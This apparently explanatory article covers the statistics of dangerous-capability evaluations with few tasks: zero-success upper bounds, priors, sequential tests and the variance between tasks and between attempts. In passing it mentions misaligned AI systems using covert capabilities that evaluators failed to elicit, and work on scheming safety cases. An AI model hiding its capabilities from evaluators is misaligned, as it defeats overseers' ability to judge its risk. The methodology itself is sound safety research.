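# Drawing conclusions from dangerous capability evaluations with only dozens of tasks

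## Tasks, attempts and claims that a model lacks a capability

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. An evaluator gives the model a set of tasks, along with software tools and a computing budget, and scores the results. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), an account of practice among AI developers, lists the usual subjects as cyberattacks, some kinds of autonomous behaviour, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Several developers have specified in advance which capabilities they would consider intolerable without safeguards, such as giving significant help to people with basic technical training who want to build one of these weapons. They test new models against those thresholds and use the results in decisions about safeguards and further development. A model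 that fails the tasks may be released with weaker safeguards, so it matters a great deal what a failure shows.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects cyber tasks called capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to retrieve a secret string, the flag. In one, a web server asks for a one-time password. Its source files leak a username and password, and the code that checks the one-time password has a bug. The model has to find and exploit both weaknesses to reach the flag. It scores 1 for the right string and 0 otherwise.

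In biology, *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to write a script for a laboratory robot to join pieces of DNA by a standard method. A program then checks whether the script runs and whether the volumes and incubation are right. The task is routine molecular biology, but it belongs in a biosecurity test because assembling DNA is also a step towards obtaining a hazardous sequence.

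One autonomy task in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster by writing custom code for graphics processors, without breaking any of its functions. This takes a skilled person about eight hours. The task stands in for long technical work without supervision; faster trading tools are not a concern in themselves.

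All of these tasks are substitutes for the harmful activity. Checking directly whether a model can develop a bioweapon would be dangerous, as *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) points out, so developers use safe "proxy tasks" that are supposed to track the same ability. Every conclusion an evaluator draws about danger therefore depends on how well the substitutes track the ability in question.

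### Why the task sets are small

Benchmarks of general knowledge often run to thousands of questions. Sets of dangerous capability tasks rarely come close.

| Task set | Content | Number of tasks | Human time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (Zhang and colleagues) | Capture-the-flag challenges from four competitions | 40 | 2 minutes to 24 hours 54 minutes for the first team to solve it |
| RE-Bench (in the suite of Kwa and colleagues) | Machine-learning research engineering | 7 | 8 hours |
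| ABC-Bench (Liu and colleagues) | Biology with software tools | 3, with up to 10 variants each | Up to 5 hours allowed |

The first reason evaluations have so few tasks is that each one takes expert labour. Many existing capture-the-flag challenges do not work because they depend on several files and servers, so the Cybench team wrote a solution script for every task to prove that it was solvable. A model's failure on a broken task would not be evidence that it lacks the capability. Collecting human comparison data takes even more labour. Liu and colleagues recruited biologists who could program and had doctorates or equivalent experience, and they spent 175 hours on three tasks. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed human attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and still had to estimate completion times for 21 tasks themselves.

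Long tasks are also slow and expensive to run on models, and evaluators work to a deadline. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio, an outside tester of OpenAI's latest flagship model, got access on October 26, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its final report on November 13, according to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). METR, the research organisation behind the work of Kwa and colleagues, warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that limited capacity may force it to measure some models late or skip them.

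Evaluators also keep some test material secret. Liu and colleagues published the prompts for two of their tasks and withheld the third, on getting past the screening of DNA orders. The testing company behind Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. Some material is scarce because models must not have seen it before. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict which biological hypotheses an experiment will support. The test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics.

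A claim that a strong model lacks some capability has to rest on hard tasks, and even a fairly large set can have few of them. METR (2026) expanded its suite of autonomy tasks from 170 to 228, but only 31 of the 228 would take a human eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those 31. It also reported that relatively few tasks in the suite were still beyond the latest models. Reports on new models can use even fewer tasks. The agentic biology section of the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses two of the three ABC-Bench tasks.

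### Two sample sizes

The running example is an invented evaluation with 40 tasks, of which 10 are easy, 20 medium and 10 hard. The evaluator lets one model attempt each task ten times, with the same tools and budget throughout, and the model never succeeds.

This evaluation has two sample sizes, 40 tasks and 400 attempts. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it may solve a task on one run and fail it on the next. Repeated attempts average out this luck, but it takes different tasks to show how far the result carries over to problems the evaluator did not include. Kwa and colleagues ran each model about eight times per task, and Liu and colleagues ran theirs ten times, but ABC-Bench still has only three tasks. Its variants are better evidence of this than repeated attempts, but weaker evidence than new tasks, because a model that lacks the key idea for a design problem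 would probably fail ten versions of it with different DNA sequences.

The basic quantity is the *per-task success probability*, the chance that a model solves a given task in one attempt with a given set of tools and a given budget. Evaluators can't observe it directly, so they estimate it from repeated attempts. Three successes in ten, for example, suggest a probability of about 30%. Each attempt counts as either a success or a failure, so if a task gives partial credit, the evaluator has to choose a cut-off. Kwa and colleagues based theirs on human performance.

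*Pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over the tasks. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, again averaged over the tasks. For a task with success probability p, and attempts that do not influence each other, that chance is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Suppose a set has two tasks, and a model solves one of them half the time and the other never. Its pass@1 is 25% and its pass@10 is just under 50%, because extra attempts rescue only the task it can sometimes do. A second model with a 25% chance at each task has the same pass@1, but its pass@10 is about 94%. (Estimating pass@k from a limited number of runs takes a formula of its own.)

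Any such figure is an estimate, and a *confidence interval* expresses how far off it could be. If an evaluator repeated the whole evaluation many times and calculated a 95% confidence interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value. When the concern is danger, the upper end matters most. The *95% upper bound* is the highest success rate that would still produce a result as low as the observed one at least 5% of the time. If a model fails a single task in all five attempts, the upper bound is about 45%, because a model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all five about 5% of the time. For zero successes in n independent trials, the rule of three approximates the upper bound as 3/n.

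"Repeating the evaluation" could, however, mean making new attempts at the same tasks or drawing a fresh set of tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, gives the two readings separate names. *Benchmark accuracy* is performance on the fixed questions in the set, while *generalized accuracy* is performance across the task population that the set stands for. In *New Report*, NIST's announcement of that work, the intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they also account for chance in which questions ended up in the set. Two models may differ clearly on the questions in the set without any detectable difference across the task population.

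### Four things "the model cannot do it" may mean

The most modest conclusion is that the model failed these tasks. In the running example, this only restates the result that all 400 attempts failed. It is true as long as the scoring worked and the tasks were solvable.

A more ambitious reading is that the model would fail most tasks of this kind. This requires the 40 tasks to represent a larger population, which has to be defined. The test tasks can differ greatly from that population. Zhang and colleagues note that a capture-the-flag challenge typically demonstrates one skill in a self-contained way, while real hacking may chain several vulnerabilities together. The claim is also weak, because a model that fails nine tasks in ten satisfies it even though the task it completes may be the one that matters.

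Someone might instead claim that the model succeeds in less than a stated share of attempts at tasks from this population, say 1%. Stating a rate makes the claim checkable, but it also requires deciding how low is low enough. An attacker who can easily retry may tolerate a low success rate, because with a 1% chance per attempt, 300 independent attempts produce at least one success about 95% of the time.

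The strongest reading of the claim that a model lacks a capability is that no elicitation would make the model succeed. Elicitation includes the prompts, tools, computing budget and further training used to bring out what a model can do. On this reading, the claim covers every possible method, including those nobody has invented yet.

A safety decision needs the claim about a stated rate, for the right population of tasks and under elicitation at least as good as the relevant adversary could manage. A record of failures is not enough, and neither is the claim that the model would fail most tasks, because it leaves unmeasured the dangerous share that the model might complete. The claim about all possible elicitation is usually more than the decision requires. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) acknowledges that, for misuse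 by people, evaluators need only consider what people can elicit. What people can elicit depends on how the model is released. If a developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), outsiders can retrain it as they like, and the developer cannot recall it.

It is harder to decide where the rate should come from. Clymer and colleagues define a deployment as safe if the probability of catastrophe is below some threshold, and give 0.1% as an example. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, prefer a qualitative threshold, because tying test results to a numerical risk would suggest "a level of calculability and rigour that is currently not within reach". Their objection is reasonable for risk, but a success rate on tasks is a much more modest claim than a probability of catastrophe, and an evaluator can state it without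 estimating that probability.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe to use in a particular setting. Its simplest form for AI is the inability argument, which does not rely on safeguards. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as an argument that the system is "not capable enough to cause serious harm even if it attempts to".

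As Clymer and colleagues set out the argument, a red team (people whose job is to think like an attacker) first lists the strategies by which users or the AI system could cause an unacceptable outcome if nothing restrained them. The team then designs proxy tasks so that a system that cannot do them could not carry out the strategies either. Developers fine-tune the model on these tasks (train it further, for instance on human demonstrations) and find that it still fails. The argument also requires that fine-tuning reliably brings out the ability, that the model will not acquire it later through learning or modification, and that the red team is competitive with real users and AI systems at finding harmful strategies.

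If the harm requires the proxy ability and the model lacks that ability, the model can't cause the harm. But saying that the model is "unable" to do the tasks doesn't specify a success rate, and a few dozen tasks can at best provide an estimate of one. Goemans and colleagues' template makes the step from failed tasks to a missing ability explicit. It replaces the claim that a model is poor at discovering vulnerabilities with the claim that it fails a set of vulnerability-discovery tasks, and adds a side-claim that the tasks and test conditions represent the real world. When the set is small, the conclusion depends heavily on that side-claim.

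Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, come closer to a statistical version. They describe most dangerous capability evaluations as a four-step procedure:

1. Map the capabilities that could lead to harm and how they depend on one another.
2. Choose tasks that measure those capabilities.
3. Run each task and turn the result into a probability that the model can solve it.
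4. Combine those probabilities into one for the dangerous capability as a whole.

Balesni and colleagues add that, in practice, evaluators usually do not assign explicit probabilities. The procedure also assumes that the map leaves out no relevant capability, that the tasks cover the map (or that failure on the existing tasks predicts failure on the missing ones), that the tasks are realistic, and that elicitation gets close to the model's maximum performance. No minimum number of tasks is given for any of these assumptions, although Balesni and colleagues recommend larger and more varied sets to make the tasks more relevant.

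Current safety arguments still rely partly on claims that a model lacks a capability. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, the first claim in the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings is that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The first limitation listed there is that the models' covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

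### The lower-bound objection

Barnett and Thiergart think the argument relies too heavily on testing. A model that completes a task can certainly do it, so evaluators have a lower bound on its capabilities. They argue that failure doesn't establish an upper bound, because there is no principled way to tell whether evaluators have drawn out the best the model can do. In their main example, GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, exploited 5% of one class of software vulnerabilities on a benchmark. With different supporting software, it exploited 71% on a single attempt.

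This objection seems decisive against the claim that no elicitation would make a model succeed, because a finite number of tests cannot rule out an unlimited range of methods. It is much weaker against a claim about a stated rate under stated conditions. Barnett and Thiergart themselves accept that a model's score on a standardised set of questions supports a statistical prediction about other questions from the same set, and such a prediction can have an upper limit as well as a lower one. They also grant that evaluators could in principle assess misuse of an existing model, provided the evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, though they doubt that current evaluations meet this condition. They are more pessimistic about a misaligned system acting on its own, since it might use abilities that no human evaluator managed to bring out.

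The disagreement is largely about the gap between what evaluators got the model to do and what someone else could get it to do. Clymer and colleagues accept that this gap exists and try to allow for it with a "margin of safety", meaning evidence that the model is far from having the dangerous ability. Developers can gather this evidence by testing the model on component skills and on easier versions of the tasks. A model that narrowly fails a hard task may need only better tools, while one that also fails the easy version has further to go, which is a good reason to include easy tasks in a set meant to detect dangerous capabilities.

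## What zero successes prove: the rule of three

When a model fails every trial, the usual formula for error bars doesn't work. It multiplies by the observed success rate, which is zero, so it gives an interval of zero plus or minus zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for doctors, notes that clinical studies with no adverse events often left the interval out. However, an exact interval can be derived in three lines of algebra.

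### Deriving the bound

Let p be the chance of success on each trial, where a trial is for now one attempt at one task. If the trials do not affect one another, the chance of failing all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance is exactly 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

1 − p = 0.05^(1/n)

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Taking natural logarithms of the first line gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np is close to 3 and p is close to 3/n, which is the rule of three. The approximation is always slightly too high, which makes it conservative.

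| Trials (n) | Exact bound, no successes | 3/n | Upper end of two-sided 95% interval, no successes | Exact bound, one success | Exact bound, two successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% | 30.8% | 39.4% | 50.7% |
| 12 | 22.1% | 25% | 26.5% | 33.9% | 43.8% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% | 16.8% | 21.6% | 28.3% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 7.5% | 8.8% | 11.3% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 6.2% |

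The exact bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% risk of error is at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper end solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025, which gives roughly 3.7/n. After zero successes the lower end is zero however many trials there were, a limitation that *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes for tests of harmful output. An evaluator who only wants to know how capable the model might be can therefore use the one-sided bound. Published intervals are often two-sided, so comparing two reports requires checking which kind each one gives.

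If the model succeeds once in n trials, the upper bound on its success rate is the rate p at which there is a 5% chance of zero or one success. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05 gives roughly 4.7/n. For two successes, the bound is about 6.3/n. In 40 trials, a single success raises the bound from 7.2% to 11.3%. It also proves that the model can solve that task, which may matter more than the change in the bound.

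In the running example, one attempt at each of the 40 tasks would give a bound of 7.2%. The evaluator made ten attempts at each, and can count a task as solved if any of the ten succeeded. That still gives 40 trials, but the 7.2% bound now applies to pass@10, which is a stronger result because pass@1 can never be higher than pass@10. Treating all 400 attempts as separate trials would give a bound of 0.75%, but attempts at the same task are not independent evidence about other tasks. If the danger lies in the hard tasks, only ten of the trials are relevant and the bound is 25.9%, so the evaluator can't rule out that the model would solve one hard task in four.

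### What the calculation assumes

*Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) uses the same bound to limit false alarms from a detector of AI-written text, and states the conditions for using it. The evaluator must fix the number of trials before seeing any results, and the trials must be independent. Documents with the same author or derived from the same prompt may not be independent. Capability tasks have the same problem when one person writes several of them around a single trick.

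The bound depends on what the evaluator counts as a trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, includes a check for false alarms across 20 physical components. The check found none, which gives an upper bound of 13.9% on the false-alarm rate, below the 20% tolerance set in advance. Counting each component separately under each operating condition gives zero in 54 and a bound of 5.4%. The protocol treats this second figure as descriptive and bases its verdict on the 20 components. It also limits the claim to the kinds of component sampled.

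The derivation uses a single rate p, although real tasks differ in difficulty. The bound still holds for the average success rate, because independent trials with different rates are never more likely to all fail than trials that all have the average rate. But it doesn't hold for each task. A model with a 90% chance of success at one task and no chance at the other 39 has an average rate of only 2.25%, and with one attempt per task it would fail all 40 one time in ten.

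Extending the bound to a population of tasks also requires assuming that the tested tasks are a random sample of it. Evaluators usually write or choose tasks by hand, and the calculation can't correct for leaving out the kind of task the model would have solved.

### A rule from medicine

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand made the rule widely known in 1983 with their *Journal of the American Medical Association* article "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, the rule first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and its origin is unknown.

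One of their examples concerns contrast agents, which radiologists give patients to make scans clearer. The established agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A new agent has caused none in its first 167. By the rule of three, its true rate could be as high as 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the established agent's rate.

Eypasch and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gallbladder. None of the series reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb, but the upper bounds on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series. They called it premature or even irresponsible to recommend an operation based on one such study.

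Drug regulators use the same arithmetic in their requirements. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), an international guideline on drugs for long-term use, accepts 100 patients treated for a year as part of the safety evidence. If none has a serious adverse event, that counts as reasonable assurance that the yearly rate is at most 3%. Regulators don't expect trials before approval to characterise events rarer than 1 in 1,000. They can accept this limit partly because they keep monitoring a drug after approval and can withdraw it, whereas a developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights.

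Medical reviewers also consider how thoroughly a study looked for adverse events. For any report of zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* raises the question of how thorough the detection methods were before the question of how many patients took part. In an AI evaluation, the equivalent of thorough detection is good elicitation. Forty failures give the same 7.2% upper bound whether the model had good tools or poor ones, but a bound measured with poor tools applies only to the model with poor tools.

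### How much the prior decides

Like any confidence interval, a 95% upper bound of 7.2% describes how a procedure performs over many evaluations. It does not mean the true rate has a 95% probability of being below 7.2%. To state a probability for this particular model, the evaluator needs a *prior*, which describes how plausible each rate was before the test. The evaluator then uses Bayes' rule to combine the prior with the results into a *posterior*.

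For success rates, statisticians usually choose a prior from the beta family. A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior works like a record of *a* earlier successes and *b* earlier failures, and *n* new failures turn it into Beta(*a*, *b* + *n*). The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives every rate from 0 to 100% equal weight. After *n* failures and no successes, it puts the chance of success on the next trial at 1/(*n* + 2), a case of Laplace's rule of succession. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 100%, so a run of failures moves the estimate towards zero faster.

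| Trials, all failures | Uniform prior: rate with 95% of the posterior below it | Uniform prior: chance of success on next trial | Jeffreys prior: rate with 95% of the posterior below it | Jeffreys prior: chance of success on next trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23.8% | 8.3% | 17.1% | 4.5% |
| 20 | 13.3% | 4.5% | 9.0% | 2.4% |
| 40 | 7.0% | 2.4% | 4.7% | 1.2% |
| 100 | 2.9% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 0.5% |

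The uniform prior almost reproduces the rule of three, giving a 95% upper bound of about 3/(n + 1) instead of 3/n. The Jeffreys prior gives bounds about a third lower. Both priors are reputed to be neutral, but after ten failures their bounds differ by almost seven percentage points. More trials narrow that gap, although the ratio between the bounds hardly changes. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that the disagreement can be much worse. Other symmetric priors, with still more weight at the extremes, can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, favour the uniform prior among the supposedly neutral ones.

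Winkler and colleagues prefer an informative prior to a neutral one. A symmetric prior puts half its weight on rates above 50%, which nobody believed about the contrast agent. Their prior starts from the old agent's rate of 0.15% and gives a 95% chance that the new agent's rate is under 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, that 95% bound falls to 0.11%, compared with 1.8% from the rule of three, and most of the difference comes from the prior.

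For AI models, such a prior could easily raise the 95% figure instead of lowering it. Suppose an earlier model solved two of ten similar tasks, and the evaluator adopts Beta(2, 8) for its successor. After 40 failures the 95% figure is 9.3%, higher than under either neutral prior. Even 9.3% may be too low, because new models tend to be more capable than old ones, while a new contrast agent has no general tendency to be more dangerous. With a few dozen tasks, an evaluator who reports a posterior should therefore also report the prior, and preferably the results under a less favourable one.

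Winkler and colleagues also warn that a cautious estimate can stop being cautious when it is used in another calculation. Their example is a baby who tested positive for a rare disorder, after the test had given about 13,000 correct negative results. The chance that the baby had the disorder was 1.8% using the rule of three for the false-positive rate, but 5.3% using their posterior average instead. Similarly, an AI evaluator who used an old model's upper bound as the baseline for a new model could understate the new model's improvement.

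### Absence as a hypothesis test

An evaluator can also use the bound in reverse, by choosing a success rate in advance and calculating how many failures it would take to rule that rate out. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, ICML 2026) sets up claims of absence this way. The evaluator chooses a safety threshold p₀, provisionally assumes that the model's success rate is at least p₀, and claims the capability is absent only if the results would be sufficiently unlikely under that assumption.

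A model with no successes in n trials passes the test at the 5% significance level if (1 − p₀)ⁿ is at most 0.05, where p₀ is the threshold success rate. This takes 29 trials for a threshold of 10%, 59 for 5%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. The 40 tasks of the running example are enough for the 10% threshold but not for the 5% one. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would fail all 40 tasks about 13% of the time, so no model can pass at the 5% threshold, even if it fails every task.

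An evaluator who runs only the minimum number of trials may fail to confirm absence even when the model's rate really is below the threshold. The test's chance of confirming absence in that case is its *power*. If the threshold is 5% and the model's true rate is 1%, there is a 55% chance of seeing no successes in 59 trials, so the evaluator would fail to confirm absence nearly half the time. Allowing one success requires 93 trials and raises the power to 76%. Allowing two requires 124 trials and raises it to 87%.

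Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and found several widely cited evaluations with negative findings to be underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. Turning a policy statement into a success rate takes interpretation, and a reader who inferred a higher threshold could judge the evaluations less harshly. Evaluators could avoid this dispute by stating the threshold, p₀, before the test.

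An evaluator can save trials by checking the results along the way, but only with a rule designed for repeated checks. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated an experiment in which two groups of pupils did not differ. Testing once at the end found a false difference 5.1% of the time, while testing at up to 100 points along the way with the same unadjusted criterion found one 37.6% of the time. Capability tests have a milder version of this problem. Suppose an evaluator wants a bound under 10%, checks after 29 trials, and extends the test to 46 and then 61 if there are too many successes to establish that bound. A model with a true success rate of exactly 10% would pass about 9% of the time instead of 5%.

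Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. The evaluator picks the threshold p₀ and a lower rate p₁ that would count as clearly safe, and keeps a running score. In the form given by *Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (2026), the score after n trials with S successes is

S × ln(p₁/p₀) + (n − S) × ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)).

If p₀ is 10% and p₁ is 1%, each failure adds about 0.095 to the score and each success subtracts 2.30. With both error rates set at 5%, the evaluator declares the capability absent when the score reaches 2.94, and stops without declaring it absent if the score falls to −2.94. If every trial fails, the score reaches 2.94 after 31 trials. A fixed-length test with the same error rates takes 61 trials, while the sequential test takes roughly 40 on average for a model whose true success rate is 1%. Bukkapatnam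 and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% on average when the capability is truly absent, which is attractive when each task takes a model many hours. However, the tasks must be run in random order, because an evaluator who ran the hard ones first could stop before reaching any that the model can do.

An evaluator who tests several capabilities has more chances to declare one absent by mistake. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi offer two corrections. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of capabilities, so with five capabilities each test runs at the 1% level. The bound after 40 failures then rises from 7.2% to 10.9%, and the running example no longer meets even the 10% threshold. The less strict Simes procedure ranks the capabilities by strength of evidence and compares the strongest result with 1%, the next with 2%, and so on up to 5%. On its own, it supports only the conclusion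 that at least one of the five is absent.

Whether a correction is necessary depends on the decision. If a developer releases a model only when it passes all five tests, testing each capability at the 5% level is enough, because a model with any one of the capabilities has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for it. A correction is needed when the developer acts on each claim of absence separately, for instance by dropping a different safeguard for each one.

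### How much a clean result should change someone's mind

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, measures the weight of a clean result more directly. The paper is about red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful replies out of a model and count how often they succeed. Kaur compares an unacceptable harm rate pᵤ with an acceptable one pₛ, usually half as high. The *likelihood ratio* of a clean result is the chance of seeing it at the unacceptable rate divided by the chance of seeing it at the acceptable one:

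[(1 − pᵤ)/(1 − pₛ)]ⁿ

The new odds that the model is unacceptable are the earlier odds multiplied by this ratio. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio of 0.1 cuts them tenfold. AdvBench, a widely used set, has 520 prompts. If the two rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result on all 520 cuts the odds almost fourteenfold. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the ratio is 0.77, so the same result is very weak evidence.

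The rarer a harm is, the less a test with no successes shows, and below some rate no feasible test is large enough. That rate is about −ln τ / (N(1 − r)), where N is the most trials anyone can run, τ is the required likelihood ratio, and r is the acceptable rate as a share of the unacceptable one. With 100,000 trials and a requirement only to halve the odds that the rate is unacceptable, it is about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur argues that if help with biological or nuclear weapons is this rare, developers should stop asking for bigger test sets and look for other evidence, but does not claim that it is this rare.

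Kaur then checked eight published suites against these requirements. If the true harm rate is 1%, a suite needs 299 prompts to keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5%, and seven of the eight have that many. If the rate is 0.1%, it needs 2,995, but the largest suite has only 2,100. None of the eight had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. Kaur assumed the harm rates and took only the number of prompts from each suite, so the audit covers size but not quality. It also includes two suites that don't count harmful replies, one that measures excessive refusal and one made of multiple-choice questions.

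Small tests can still be powerful if their results differ sharply between safe and unsafe models. Kaur imagines a red-team campaign that would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign cuts the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, or by 3.17 bits, where each bit halves the odds. A fixed set of prompts with a harm rate of 0.1% would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. If a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, five failures provide less evidence than one failure of the first campaign. These rates are illustrations, and no one has measured them for a real procedure. Each campaign also counts as only one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply.

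The ninefold figure, which would help evaluations with only dozens of tasks, assumes that only two success rates are possible. Suppose a model fails two independent trials. If its success rate must be either 90% or 10%, the odds against 90% rise 81-fold. If the rate could be anything, the 95% upper bound after two failures is still 78%, and a model with a 30% rate would fail both trials about half the time. A sharp test can quickly rule out reliable success, but it takes many more trials to rule out occasional success, which may be enough for an attacker who can retry.

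Harmful output also differs from capability because it depends on willingness as well as ability. A model may be able to write an exploit but refuse to. When harm rates are high enough, seeing only one harmful reply in a long test can favour the safer hypothesis, because the riskier one predicts more. By contrast, a single genuine success at a capability task shows that the model can do it. Kaur treats capability separately and concludes that a null result barely distinguishes a model that could never do something under any elicitation from one that could. This agrees with Barnett and Thiergart's objection to claims about all possible methods.

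The same arithmetic applies to tasks as to prompts. In the running example, 40 failures cut the odds of a 10% success rate against a 1% rate by a factor of about 45, but cut the odds of 1% against 0.5% by a factor of only 1.2. Capability tasks have one advantage, which is that a model without the skill will rarely find a hidden flag by luck, so how much a failure proves depends mostly on how often a capable model would have succeeded with the same tools and budget.

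To measure that, Kaur recommends a *positive control*, a reference model known to have the capability. Another model's failure on all 40 tasks is strong evidence that it lacks the capability if the reference model solves nine tasks in ten, but weak evidence if the reference model solves only one in twenty. There may be no such reference model yet for the most dangerous capabilities. Human experts can show that the tasks are solvable, but not how often these prompts and tools would bring out the ability in a model that has it.

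## Why more attempts cannot replace more tasks

Once a task works, running it again takes only computing time, so an evaluator with 40 tasks who wants more data will usually run each task several times. This makes the score more precise, but the number of tasks limits how precise it can get.

### Splitting the variance

In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) calculate how much uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks and how much from luck within each task. They treat an evaluation as drawing tasks at random from a population, then drawing the model's attempts at each task.

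Suppose there are M tasks with N attempts at each, and pᵢ is the per-task success probability for task i. The *mean pass rate*, the share of attempts that succeed, is the estimate of pass@1. Its variance measures how much it would change if someone repeated the whole evaluation with new tasks. The derivation takes three steps:

1. On a single task, luck makes the share of successes vary from one batch of N attempts to the next, with variance pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/N.
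2. Averaging over M tasks divides this by M. If w is the average of p(1 − p) across the task population, luck within tasks contributes w/(NM).
3. A different draw of tasks would have had different success probabilities. If τ² is the variance of those probabilities across the population, the choice of tasks contributes τ²/M.

The total is the sum of the two contributions:

variance of the mean pass rate = (τ² + w/N) / M

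Adding tasks shrinks both terms, while adding attempts per task shrinks only the second. An evaluator who counts every attempt as an independent trial in effect uses (τ² + w)/(NM), which wrongly divides the variation between tasks by the total number of attempts.

Suppose a model's average success probability is 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between tasks, so τ² is 0.09. Because each attempt either succeeds or fails, w equals 0.3 × 0.7 − 0.09, or 0.12. The table gives the standard error (the square root of the variance) for 40 tasks, in percentage points.

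| Attempts per task | Standard error for the task population | Standard error for these 40 tasks only | Standard error if every attempt counts as independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.2 | 5.5 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Unlimited | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |

Going from one attempt per task to ten is a real improvement, but further attempts add almost nothing. Running 94 tasks once each could do better than running 40 tasks with unlimited attempts.

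Milletarì and Kundu show the same effect in simulated data with 20 tasks and 20 attempts at each. The correct standard error is 7.3 points, while pooling all 400 attempts gives 2.5. The pooled figure keeps falling as they add attempts, up to 100 per task, although the evaluation still has only 20 tasks.

An evaluator can average the attempts at each task and calculate the standard error from the spread of those 40 averages. This accounts for both sources of variance, so the evaluator doesn't have to estimate them separately.

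### How much repetition helps on real tasks

The benefit of repetition depends on how w compares with τ². In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. Unlimited repetition would narrow the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the model that gained most, compared with 35% in the worked example above. Repetition helped so little because the models passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of problems. Other evaluations may gain more, because these models ran at a setting that makes their output less random than usual, and few of the problems were of middling difficulty for them.

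Agents show a similar pattern. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted 128 tasks eight times each. It failed 83 of them every time, solved 10 every time, and had mixed results on the other 35. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a model operating a computer completed 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and six in none of them. However, an agent that fails a task in all eight attempts may still have a success rate of up to 31% on that task.

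Repetition can still be good value when new tasks are expensive. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of attempts per task that gives the most precision for a fixed budget:

√(w/τ² × cost of a new task / cost of one attempt)

In the worked example, ten attempts per task are optimal if building a new task costs as much as 75 attempts. That ratio is plausible for a short task that an expert has to write and check, but less plausible when each attempt takes a model many hours. Repeating each task also lets an evaluator estimate w and τ² separately, which is impossible with one attempt per task. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three attempts per task were enough for this.

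### Four hundred failures in the running example

In the running example, the model fails all 400 attempts, so the estimates of w and τ² are both zero and the variance formula gives a standard error of zero. The evaluator has to use an upper bound instead.

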